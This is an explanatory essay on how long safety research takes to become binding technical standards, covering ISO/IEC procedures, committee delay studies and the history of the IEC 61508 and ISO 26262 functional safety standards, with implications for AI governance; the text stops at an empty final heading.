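# How long safety research takes to become binding technical standards, and what that predicts for AI

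## What a binding standard is and where the delay is counted from

A technical standard is a published document of requirements or guidance that a recognised standards body has agreed on. Standards specify, for example, the pitch of a screw thread, the tests a car's brake controller has to pass and the way a browser encrypts a payment. Most start out voluntary. A standard becomes binding when a law, regulator, licence or contract obliges someone to follow it, or when following it becomes the accepted way to show compliance with the law.

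Many safety requirements began as research findings. For example, an engineer reports that a type of component fails in an unexpected way. Years later, a committee writes a requirement to address the failure, and later still, manufacturers may no longer be able to sell products that don't meet it. Industrial control systems, driving automation, medical software and cybersecurity have all gone through this process, and their history is the main evidence on how long AI safety research might take to become binding on AI developers.

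### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The suspicion that law trails technology, usually called the pacing problem, is much older than the current argument about AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". A multi-author book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), had already used "The Pacing Problem" as its subtitle.

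One complaint is that legislators write rules around the science of the day. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act tied a series of increasingly strict requirements to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. Seven years later the Environmental Protection Agency changed both the limit and how it was measured, and the series no longer made sense. Another complaint is that the bodies able to fix such rules have slowed down, because agencies must do more analysis before issuing a regulation and a single court case can take years.

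David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different problem in a 1980 book. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is young enough to control easily, society does not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This dilemma calls for a different remedy from the pacing problem, with which it is often confused. If the trouble is slow procedure, faster procedure solves it. Collingridge's dilemma would remain even if legislatures could act instantly, because they would lack the facts early on and later face an industry with a stake in keeping things as they are.

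*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and rejects the extreme reading, on which control always comes too early or too late. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up later, though catching up this way counts as success only where the damage done in the meantime is reversible. Catching up was easier when a new technology did harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or when engineers could build precaution into a small number of well-run facilities, as in nuclear power. It was harder with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people react to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to belong among the hard cases. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance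 Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to it, on the grounds that generative AI spread faster than policy and that many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

Neither idea includes an estimate of the delay. Whether law trails technology by three years or twenty depends on which events mark the start and end of it, and identifying those events requires knowing how standards develop.

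### Who writes standards

The two best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national standards bodies, which vote on the standards. The European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, alongside ETSI for telecommunications, and they can adopt an international text unchanged. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that issues its own guidance and cryptographic standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols. Its participants are individual engineers, and countries do not vote. Industries also have their own bodies, such as SAE International for vehicles.

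Procedures differ, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds a common sequence: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and periodic review. This section follows ISO's version in detail because so many safety standards pass through it.

### How a proposal becomes an ISO standard

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have worked under a single rulebook, the Directives, Part 1, which they published that summer (ISO/IEC, 2026). In the table below, "participating members" are the national bodies that have signed up to participate actively in the committee.

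| Stage | Document | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with at least four or five of them (depending on committee size) supplying experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
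| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | The same double threshold |
| Publication | International Standard | Within 6 weeks | No further vote |

The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and a sustained objection is not a veto. In the later ballots, a national body that votes no must give technical reasons, or the secretariat does not count its vote. But if forty countries vote on an enquiry draft, eleven of them can still stop it by voting no with reasons.

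A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, or the enquiry stage six months before that limit. The committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. In a May circular, ISO (2026) described this as a single, stricter timeline that replaces several. In ISO's old planning charts, the former tracks ran for 18, 24 or 36 months from approval of the proposal to publication.

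So the 36 months now end before the final vote and publication. ISO/IEC then allow up to 12 weeks to send out the final draft, six weeks for the vote and six weeks to publish. Before the 36 months there may be a preliminary stage of up to 24 months, which does not count towards the limit, and the 12-week vote on the proposal. These are limits rather than measured durations. A project that used all the time allowed, including the extension, would take about six years and eight months from its first entry in the work programme to publication without breaking a rule.

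Voting takes little of the time. At the default lengths, comments on one committee draft and the enquiry vote take 20 weeks of the 36 months. The rest goes on drafting, answering comments, all of which the committee must respond to, and finding a text that enough countries will accept.

A committee can issue requirements sooner than through a full standard. While a subject is still developing, it can publish a Technical Specification after an eight-week vote with a two-thirds majority and no enquiry stage. For an urgent market need, it can start a publicly available specification, which is an interim document, by simple majority. Because either may contain requirements, a lag measured to the first interim document will be shorter than one measured to the full standard on the same subject.

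A finding that appears the year after a standard is published may have to wait for the next edition. According to the AI Standards Hub, the gap between reviews is usually five years at most, and a review need not lead to a revision. From May 2027, ISO committees will set a "stability date" for each document, which marks the end of the period in which they expect it to stay unchanged. They must decide the document's future before that date.

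### Four routes from voluntary to binding

The most direct way for a standard to become binding is citation in law. A regulation names the standard, and the text of the standard then has the force of the regulation. American agencies do this often because a 1995 act directs them to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible, as NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* sets out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the citation covers only the approved edition, not later revisions. PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, therefore had to issue a new rule to bring updated editions of 19 industry standards into its regulations. This matters for any measurement of delay because a committee can correct a standard while the law still requires the uncorrected edition.

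The European Union mostly relies on presumption of conformity. The law sets out essential requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards that give them technical content. If the Commission finds that a standard matches the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, a product that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and public authorities bear the burden of proving otherwise. Manufacturers may show compliance another way, but few want to because they would have to build the whole argument themselves, so most follow the standard even though it is nominally voluntary. An existing international standard does not automatically qualify. The Commission judged that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, did not fit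 the EU AI Act's requirements for quality management, and requested a new one.

A regulator can also recognise a standard without writing it into law. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of recognised standards for medical devices, and a manufacturer that declares conformity with one can submit less evidence on the points it covers. Firms are under less pressure to follow these standards than ones cited in law, but a firm that ignores the list should expect more questions.

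Contracts and courts can make a standard binding without a regulator. A buyer may refuse any supplier that lacks a certificate, and a government buyer can lead a whole market to adopt the standard this way. The circular on federal use of standards from OMB, the White House budget office, covers procurement as well as regulation. In a negligence case, a court may treat a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. It may also require more than the industry generally does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs at fault because the tugs lacked working radio receivers, although carrying them was not yet general practice. A duty set by a court has no announced starting date, so a company may learn of it only when it loses a case.

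### Six dates and an invented finding

Six dates mark the progress of any finding that gets from research into practice. Suppose, as an invented example with invented dates, that an engineer shows that lift door sensors miss thin cords, so a door can close on a dog's lead.

| Date | Event that counts | Lift-door finding |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Someone states the finding in public | March 2004 |
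| Start of a standards project | A standards body accepts a proposal to act on it | September 2009 |
| Publication of the standard | The first standard appears that requires or recommends acting on it | September 2012 |
| Legal recognition | A law, official list or regulator names the standard | March 2014 |
| Date of obligation | Someone must act on the finding | March 2016 |
| Widespread use | Half the lifts in service have the remedy | March 2025 |

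An official of the standards body could truthfully say that the work took three years, from the start of the project to publication. The research-to-standard lag, from the engineer's paper to the published standard, is eight and a half years. The research-to-obligation lag, from the paper to the date the standard became obligatory, is 12 years. For a dog owner who cares about the lifts actually in use, the delay is 21 years if it ends when half of them meet the standard, and a different threshold would give a different figure. Comparing two fields using different pairs of dates will produce spurious differences between them.

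The dates can fall in a different order. Large buyers may insist on a remedy long before the law requires it, so it may be widely used before it is mandatory. Legislators may also set the date of obligation before the standard exists, as the EU did with its AI Act.

Measuring the delay also requires a rule for when it ends. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on AI-driven robots, Liu (2026) separately times how long effects take to become visible, how long institutions take to respond and how long help takes to reach the people affected. Liu counts a lag as over when an enforceable duty changes, a formal review opens or material support is delivered. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This rule is sensible for public policy as a whole but a little too lenient for safety requirements, because a manufacturer can go through a formal review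 without changing anything.

### Disputed beginnings and missing cases

The start of a lag is much more open to dispute than its end, which usually leaves a dated document. Suppose a maintenance firm had described the trapped leads in a trade newsletter in 1998, and a second laboratory confirmed the 2004 result only in 2007. The research-to-obligation lag is then 18, 12 or 9 years, and each figure is defensible. Someone searching backwards from a known hazard will often find an earlier mention, but a reader in 1998 could not have told that item from the many reports that came to nothing. Others can check the first public statement, but counting from it attributes to the standards process the years researchers spent convincing one another. Where the candidate dates lie far apart, a range represents the lag better than a single figure.

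Findings that never reach a standard are a harder problem. They have no end date, so a sample of completed cases leaves them out and underestimates the lag. Suppose, in another invented example, that six of ten findings reached a standard after 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 years, and the other four are still waiting after 20. The median of the completed cases is 7 years. The median of all ten is 9.5 years, and the mean is at least 12.2 and will rise as the four keep waiting. Liu describes a related effect in governance generally, where a sector can respond quickly to the deployments it sees and still lag badly if only a small share of all deployments is reported.

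Some findings should be left out because they were wrong or too minor to need a rule, and counting them as delays would overstate how long the process takes. Case histories may also be biased if writers pick the scandalously slow ones. For recent subjects, though, most of the distortion comes from the missing cases. A survey made at the end of 2026 of findings published since the start of 2020 cannot contain a completed lag of seven years, however slow the process is, and much of the research on AI safety is no older than that.

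## Statistics on how long standards take and how old their science is

Standards bodies record when each project starts and ends, so the time a committee spends on a text is the best-measured part of the delay. It may be only a small part. In the invented lift-door case, the committee's records would cover only three of the eight and a half years.

### Project durations at ISO and IEC

ISO standards published in 2002 took an average of 3.6 years to develop, according to ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 19*, a 2003 circular from the board that oversees its technical committees. ISO described this as an improvement and said a main reason was that committees had started from more mature documents. It also said that some projects had exceeded the maximum time, been removed from the programme and then re-entered it at a later stage.

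Both remarks are reasons to trust the figure less. The time spent writing a mature first draft no longer counts if the draft is written before the project is officially registered. If the clock restarted for projects that came back, some of the slowest projects were counted in the average as quick ones.

The circular set a default target of three years, with a two-year track for urgent work and a four-year track for complex work. Ernst-Peter Ziethen of DIN, the German standards body, had chaired the task force behind the change, and his slides list the bottlenecks it found. Secretariats managed projects badly, chairs and secretariats didn't talk enough between meetings, and working groups had what he called "waiting for the next meeting" syndrome. None of these bottlenecks comes from the difficulty of the subject. One of his remedies was a preliminary stage for proposals that were not yet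 active projects, and work done at that stage doesn't count toward the target time.

IEC publishes a similar average every year. IEC (2026) gives these figures for the past five years:

| Year | Standards published | Average development time (months) | Share finished in under three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 569 | 30.1 | 69% |
| 2022 | 475 | 31.9 | 67% |
| 2023 | 522 | 34.3 | 67% |
| 2024 | 559 | 34.3 | 59% |
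| 2025 | 622 | 32.9 | 62% |

IEC standards published in 2025 had taken about two years and nine months on average, a little longer than in 2021, and almost four in ten had taken three years or more. The average is ten months shorter than ISO's in 2002, but the two aren't directly comparable because the bodies may measure from different events, and IEC's report doesn't define its starting point. IEC's averages also combine first standards on a subject with new editions of old ones, and safety requirements with everything else it publishes. They exclude abandoned projects, which introduces the same bias from missing cases noted earlier.

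Still, reports from two standards bodies, made more than twenty years apart, both give averages of roughly three years, so that is a usable estimate of how long a successful project spends in committee. If a safety finding took 12 years to reach a standard, committee work on the text probably took about a quarter of that time.

### Scientific papers in ISO bibliographies

Another way to time the process is to compare a standard's publication date with those of the papers it cites. The roughly 20,000 standards in ISO's collection at the end of 2017 contain about 250,000 references. About three-quarters of these are to other ISO standards. The rest are to journal articles, conference papers, doctoral theses, government reports, national standards and regulations. Matching them against Web of Science, a large index of scientific publications, identifies 10,843 distinct papers, or about one for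 every two standards.

Only a quarter of ISO standards cite any scientific paper. Most of those cite fewer than ten, and a handful cite more than fifty. Standards for medical equipment and for nanotechnology each cite about 1,000 papers in total, while those for road vehicles, packaging and textiles cite hardly any.

The age of the cited papers also varies by field. Standards in natural science, health, environmental protection and food technology cite more papers, and more recent ones, than standards for construction materials, glass and ceramics, petroleum and civil engineering. One explanation is that results pass into products faster in the first group. Another is that a young field such as nanotechnology has no old papers to cite, in which case the low age of its citations is weak evidence that results pass into products quickly.

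Even when the age of a standard's references is known exactly, it can overstate or understate the lag between research and standard. Suppose a 2015 edition cites a 1985 paper, but the requirement based on that paper first appeared in a 1992 edition. The reference is 30 years old, but the lag was seven years. The age can understate the lag when a committee cites a recent review article instead of the old experiment it describes. A bibliography doesn't mark which reference, if any, first reported the finding behind a requirement.

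A short bibliography is also poor evidence that research had no influence on a standard. According to an ISO representative who commented on this work, all ISO standards rely on outside knowledge, whether or not they list it. ISO also has a reason to keep reference lists short, because longer documents cost more to produce and buy. Engineers who know the literature on braking could write a good braking standard without citing any papers. Vehicle standards may therefore cite almost no science because of their writers' citation habits, and their bibliographies are of little help in judging how much research has influenced driving automation standards.

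The count of journal papers has two further gaps that particularly affect safety. It misses most accident investigations and government reports, which often supply the first public statement of a hazard. It also covers only ISO, while many standards for electrical control systems and medical devices come from IEC. A European version may become possible, because CEN and CENELEC spent 2024 on an EU-funded project to open the bibliographies of the standards they write themselves, according to their *Scientific References in Standards*.

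Blind and Kromer (2025), in *The role of research and other inputs for the development and impacts of standards*, asked more than 30,000 experts active in DIN where the content of standards comes from, and received almost 3,000 answers, mainly from industry. The experts rated regulation and other policy initiatives, customer requirements, and their own and collaborative research as the most relevant sources. They rated research most important for standards on measurement and testing. Safety findings that come with a test for the hazard might therefore enter standards more easily than findings that only warn of it, although the survey measured importance, not speed.

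### How a paper gets into a standard

Standards committees mostly cite papers that other scientists have already noticed. Neuhäusler and Blind (2026), in *The impact of ISO standards on the diffusion of scientific knowledge*, compared how citations of 6,754 papers changed after an ISO standard referred to them with how citations of a control group ten times as large changed over the same period. Committees' tendency to choose papers that were already highly cited was stronger than the effect of a mention on later citations. A mention did increase later citations, mainly for papers that few people had cited before.

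Papers take years to collect citations, so if committees wait for a result to become well known, part of the lag between research and standard passes before any standards body opens a project. Some of that wait is sensible, because a committee that acted on every new result would write some wrong requirements. The citation data can't show how much of the wait is sensible. They also don't prove that committees consider reputation at all, since scientists and committees may independently favor good papers.

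Interviews in late 2018 and early 2019 covered 27 German researchers who had written papers that ISO standards cite. In fewer than 10% of cases, a paper was cited without its author or a co-author taking part in standards work, and these exceptions mainly involved very well-known scientists. The interviewees described no formal procedure for finding relevant literature. Committee members brought the literature they already knew, and committees with few scientists had little interest in searching for more and often lacked the capacity to do so.

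Researchers who help write standards are unpaid for the work, and many have to find their own travel money. One interviewee said that a proper standard needs comparison tests across several laboratories, which nobody funds. Universities give researchers little credit for this work, and the standard doesn't carry its authors' names. But government research institutes often count standards work as part of the job and let staff do it in working hours. These institutes produce a negligible share of German scientific papers but about 20% of the German papers cited in ISO bibliographies. Universities produce most German papers but less than half of those cited.

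The 10% figure describes only papers that got into a standard, so it doesn't mean that a researcher who joins a committee has a 90% chance of success. Nobody interviewed the people who attended meetings for years and failed, or those whose findings had no advocate at the meetings. The interviewers also sought out authors with many cited papers, who are likely to be more active than most. Of roughly 1,500 German authors in the bibliographies, almost 1,200 had contributed to only one paper. But the interviews do illustrate one source of delay, since a finding may have to wait until someone who knows it has the time, the money and an employer's permission to attend the meetings.

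### Why internet standards slowed down

Project averages don't explain why one committee needs two years and another four. The Internet Engineering Task Force is a good place to study the difference because it archives its drafts and mailing lists publicly. Twenty-one people came to its first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) documents a marked slowdown in its standard-setting as the internet became commercial. Possible causes include harder technology, higher commercial stakes and the rules for reaching consensus.

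In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) set out to isolate the effect of commercial stakes, starting with a model of bargaining. Each member of a committee sponsors one proposal, and only one can become the standard. In every round, members pay a cost to take part and get a chance to improve their proposals. The member with the best proposal then makes the others an offer, which may include concessions such as cheap patent licences or a technical compromise. If everyone accepts, the standard is finished. Otherwise, the committee goes to another round.

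In this model some delay is useful, because proposals improve while the committee waits. The committee should continue as long as the expected improvement outweighs the burden of another round of meetings and the further delay of the standard's benefits. It will stop at the optimal time if its members don't care whose proposal wins, or if a concession benefits the person who receives it as much as it hurts the person who makes it. Delay becomes excessive only when members benefit privately from winning and a concession helps the recipient less than it hurts the person who makes it.

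In Simcoe's notation, a member whose proposal has lost accepts an offer when

π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

Here π(x, 0) is what the loser gains from a standard of quality x, b is the concession, and γ is the fraction of b that reaches the loser as value. V is what the member expects to gain from continuing to bargain, and β discounts V because it comes later.

To see how γ works, suppose a committee has two members, and continuing to bargain is worth 50 to each of them, or 100 in total. Agreeing today would give the winner 65 and the loser 40, or 105 in total, so they should agree today. But the loser needs another 10 to accept. If γ is 1, the winner can hand over 10 and keep 55, which is more than the 50 from continuing to bargain, so they agree. If γ is 0.5, the winner has to give up 20 for the loser to receive 10. That would leave the winner with only 45, so the committee keeps bargaining, even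 though the delay makes the two members worse off in total.

Comparing committees with many and few companies is not enough to test this, because the companies may have joined the committees with the hardest problems. Simcoe needed to compare standards with documents that were about as difficult but gave nobody a reason to fight. IETF working groups publish such documents, labelled "Informational" or "Experimental". They go through the same review as standards but carry no endorsement, so nobody has to comply with them. If company participation slows down standards but not these other documents, the delay is less likely to come from technical difficulty and more likely to come from conflict over the standard.

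The data cover 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to last revision, compared with 595 days for non-standards. For standards, the average rose from 490 days among drafts submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days among those submitted in 2001. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

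Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the non-standards. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which makes about eight extra months. Other ways of running the analysis give different sizes:

| Analysis | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise | Extra days with an academic or non-profit author |
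|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 234 | 156 |
| Only standards and non-standards with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 | 154 |
| The same, comparing documents within one working group | 5.4 | 162 | 92 (not significant) |
| Correcting for drafts that change track | 12.3 | 369 | 264 (not significant) |
| Standards alone, without the comparison group | 4.2 | 126 | 87 |

The effect is positive in every estimate, and the plausible range runs from about four months to a year. The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that authors can move a contested proposal out of the standards track. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before it was published as an Informational document. For the fourth row, Simcoe therefore counted words such as "MUST" and "SHALL" in each first draft as a sign of what its authors had intended. The estimate went up, so drafts changing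 track probably doesn't explain the result, although this estimate is much less precise than the others.

Company participation slowed standards most in applications and data transport, where the technology was changing fastest and firms were launching new products in the 1990s. It had less effect on standards for the basic protocols underneath, which had settled before the companies arrived.

The result for academic authors is more relevant to safety research. According to Simcoe, standards with a university or non-profit author took an extra three to six months. The suggested reason is that a large company active in many working groups can concede in one in return for support in another, or swap patent licences, while a professor with a single proposal has nothing to trade. If this carries over to ISO, researchers will have little to bargain with in working groups, even though their findings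 rarely get into a standard unless they take part. This result is weaker than the main one, though. When standards are compared within a single working group, the effect for academic and non-profit authors together is no longer distinguishable from zero. Taken separately, university authors still show a delay of about six months, while non-profit authors show no clear delay.

The eight extra months were not necessarily wasted. Simcoe found that slower standards went on to attract more citations, while slower non-standards did not. This fits the model, in which conflict makes a committee wait longer for a better proposal. But important standards may simply attract both more argument and more citations. And if the committee reaches agreement by adding everyone's favourite feature, the extra time may not improve the standard.

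### Holding out until someone gives up

An older model of committees, the war of attrition, leaves out concessions. Each side insists on its own proposal and is worse off with every month of deadlock, and the standard goes to whoever lasts longest. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, analyse a version in which only the sponsors know how good their proposals are. Delay has a different use here than in the bargaining model. It helps to select the better proposal but doesn't improve the proposals themselves.

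Farrell and Simcoe show that picking a proposal at random on the first day can be better or worse than a war of attrition, depending on the case. A neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. Reducing what the participants stand to gain from winning shortens the delay and can encourage them to improve their proposals beforehand. In a safety dispute, a regulator who is willing to decide if the committee doesn't would be an obvious candidate for the neutral party.

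Both models describe compatibility standards. Two companies with rival messaging formats usually both want a common format but disagree about which one. When a committee discusses a costly safety test, however, some members may prefer no standard at all. A deadlock saves them money, and the people it harms, such as patients or pedestrians, are mostly not on the committee. In Simcoe's model every member loses from delay, so it doesn't cover members who profit from it. It would therefore be wrong to use the eight months as a forecast for safety committees.

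 The incentive to stall could be stronger there, and a legal deadline could weaken it.

IETF standards took about two years on average, even with the extra months, so bargaining over a draft can't by itself cause a lag of a decade or more. Conflict might still cause such a lag by keeping a project from starting, but Simcoe's data wouldn't show this because they begin with the first draft.

### The 17 years in medicine

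People who write about the slow uptake of research often cite the claim that medical findings take 17 years to reach practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) examined the basis for that figure by reviewing 23 papers that quantified delays in health research. Few of the papers could be compared, because they measured different things between different points. Several estimates did come to 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, so their agreement is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the figure.

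Morris, Wooding and Grant also objected to a single number for practical reasons. A research funder who hears "17 years" doesn't learn which step takes the time, so can't tell where money or effort would shorten the delay. They wanted the field to agree on models, definitions and measures before producing more estimates.

The same caution applies to comparing medicine's 17 years with ISO's 3.6. The medical figure is meant to run from research to practice, while ISO's runs from a project to a published document, so the gap doesn't show that standards bodies work almost five times as fast as medicine. An average also leaves out the spread, which a forecast needs. Lags of 16, 17 and 18 years, for example, have the same mean as lags of 4, 10 and 37. Finding comparable lags and their spread for safety standards means following individual findings from the first paper to the first requirement,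 with the same start and end points for each.

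## Case history: functional safety of industrial and automotive control systems

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, including when components fail. In a chemical plant, for example, a protection system may close a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. These systems used to be built from electrical relays, whose failures engineers understood well. During the 1970s and 1980s, companies began replacing relays with solid-state electronics and then with computers, which could do more for less money. But computers failed in less familiar ways, and one programming mistake could appear in every copy of a product.

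IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. The IEC took 13 years to produce it, more than four times the average development time the organization reports today.

### Thirteen years to a first edition

Companies that adopted computer control early often planned it poorly and set inadequate safety requirements, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011). Bell's *Introduction to IEC 61508* dates the international response to September 1985, when the IEC set up a task group to assess whether a single standard for programmable safety systems was viable.

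National bodies moved faster. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published guidelines on programmable systems in 1987. By about 1990 Germany had two preliminary standards: DIN V 19250, which sorted risks into eight classes, and DIN V VDE 0801, which set out measures for computers. The certification company exida describes VDE 0801 as "considered law in Germany", which is probably too strong for a preliminary standard but suggests that German industry took it seriously.

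The IEC standard's main ideas came early too. Bell and Smith (1990), in *An overview of IEC draft standard*, described a draft that already contained the safety lifecycle and integrity levels, the two ideas for which the standard is now known. IEC published Part 1 on 15 December 1998 (IEC, 1998) and the last of the seven parts in 2000. So eight and a half of the 13 years came after the central ideas had been drafted. One likely reason it took so long is that the project was broad. Brazendale (1995) expected the finished text to have implications for every IEC standard on safety-related control, in fields as different as medicine, transport and process control.

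The 13 years aren't strictly comparable with IEC's averages, because they include time a group spent assessing whether a standard was viable rather than writing one. But the committee had a draft by June 1990, and the time from then to publication is still about three times the current average. Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* (2023) gives a different end date, putting the first edition in 2001, when the European version appeared.

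Meanwhile, a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), an American engineering body, was writing a standard for process plants such as refineries, published in 1996 as ANSI/ISA S84.01. A blog post from ISA says that standard introduced both the lifecycle and probabilistic targets, and that the committee was working on them in the late 1980s. The IEC draft contained a lifecycle and integrity levels six years before S84.01 came out, so it's hard to say who was first.

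### The safety lifecycle and safety integrity levels

The safety lifecycle is an ordered list of the work on a safety system, from concept to scrapping. Engineers define the equipment and its surroundings, analyse the hazards, and decide what each safety function must do and how reliably. They assign the functions to particular systems, build and install those systems, and check the result against the hazard analysis. The duties continue during operation, when anyone who wants to modify the system has to work out which earlier stages the change affects and repeat them.

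exida credits HSE's studies of accidents with promoting this idea. In *Out of Control* (1995), HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and traced about 44% of them mainly to the specification, and another fifth to changes made after the system had entered service. Design and implementation accounted for only about 15%. Although 34 incidents make a small sample, the figures suggest that a standard limited to good programming would have missed most of the problem.

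A safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how reliable a safety function has to be. Suppose a vessel would over-pressurise once every ten years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years. The protection system may then fail at most one in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. For systems that work continuously, or are needed more than about once a year, the standard uses failures per hour instead.

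| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or continuously needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Before this, companies often had rules that dictated the design itself. In exida's example, wherever a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the designer had to install a safety-rated controller and three transmitters, and the system acted when any two of the transmitters agreed. A numerical target lets the designer choose any arrangement that meets it, but checking whether a design does so requires knowing how often the parts fail. Members of the ISA committee argued about this from the start, and some predicted that manufacturers would never publish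 their failure data. Most manufacturers now provide realistic figures, according to ISA, but some base theirs on warranty returns, which make the failure rate look dangerously low.

### Why testing can't demonstrate a very low failure rate

Failure data help with hardware, where parts wear out or break at random. Software instead fails when a situation arises that its developers handled wrongly, and it will fail again whenever that situation recurs. Engineers call this a systematic failure.

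Two papers published in 1993 showed how little testing can establish about such failures when the target is very low. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote one, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London wrote the other. The basic arithmetic is short. Suppose a program fails at an average rate of λ per hour, and testers give it inputs that match real use. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

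P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

To be 95% confident that a program's failure rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a program with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, t is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 342 years. If a failure occurs and programmers correct the fault, the test must start over because the corrected program is a new one.

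Showing that a failure rate is below the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, takes a total of 34 years of operation, which 100 units can complete in about four months. For SIL 3, the same 100 units would each have to run for 34 years, by which time the product would be obsolete.

Littlewood and Strigini also found that if a program has run for t hours without failing, someone with no strong prior opinion about it should give it roughly an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year without failure is therefore decent evidence that the program will run without failing for another year, but almost no evidence about the next hundred thousand years.

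Butler and Finelli argued that having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote would not shorten the testing. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would very rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but they said nobody can assume independence, since different programmers may make the same mistake. Testers would have to show by experiment that joint failures are rare enough, which would take as long as testing a single program.

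IEC 61508 prescribes how to develop the software. Part 3 lists techniques for each stage of development and grades them for each safety integrity level (SIL), from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a program or prove things about it, are optional at SIL 1 and highly recommended at SIL 4. The standard also does not allow a target below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a single complex system.

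The link between the required methods and the numerical failure targets is a convention. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but a developer who meets all the requirements may still claim to have met the numerical target. According to IEC, the requirements are based on industry experience and judgement. That is a reasonable basis for expecting careful methods to produce better software, but it doesn't show that software written to SIL 4 fails less than once in 100 million hours. By the 1993 argument, no feasible test could show this either.

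Butler and Finelli's paper appeared in January 1993 and the software part of IEC 61508 in December 1998, an apparent lag of just under six years from research to standard. But the 1990 draft already had integrity levels for software, so the paper can't have prompted that approach. It gave a rigorous argument for something many engineers already believed. An American aviation circular had stated in 1988 that it wasn't feasible to assess how many software errors remain after testing. Counting from the circular makes the lag ten and a half years.

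### Versions for process plants and cars

IEC intended 61508 partly as a parent for standards in particular industries. Brazendale reported in 1995, before 61508 was finished, that work on a version for the process industry had recently started. IEC published that version, IEC 61511, in 2003. The edition IEC now sells dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026).

The standard for cars took much longer. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, assumes that a protection system can be considered separately from the equipment it protects, as in a chemical plant. In a car, the brakes are both the ordinary equipment and the safety system, manufacturers build the same design in huge numbers, and whether a fault hurts anyone may depend on what the driver does next. An ISO working group started on a separate standard around 2005, and ISO published it as ISO 26262 in November 2011, almost 13 years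 after IEC 61508.

ISO 26262 keeps the lifecycle but replaces SILs with four automotive levels, from A to D. Engineers choose the level by rating how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control. A loss of braking at motorway speed would score high on all three. The second edition came out in December 2018, and a third is in preparation. Both published editions deal with faults, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that a car causes even when every component works as designed.

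### How the standards became binding

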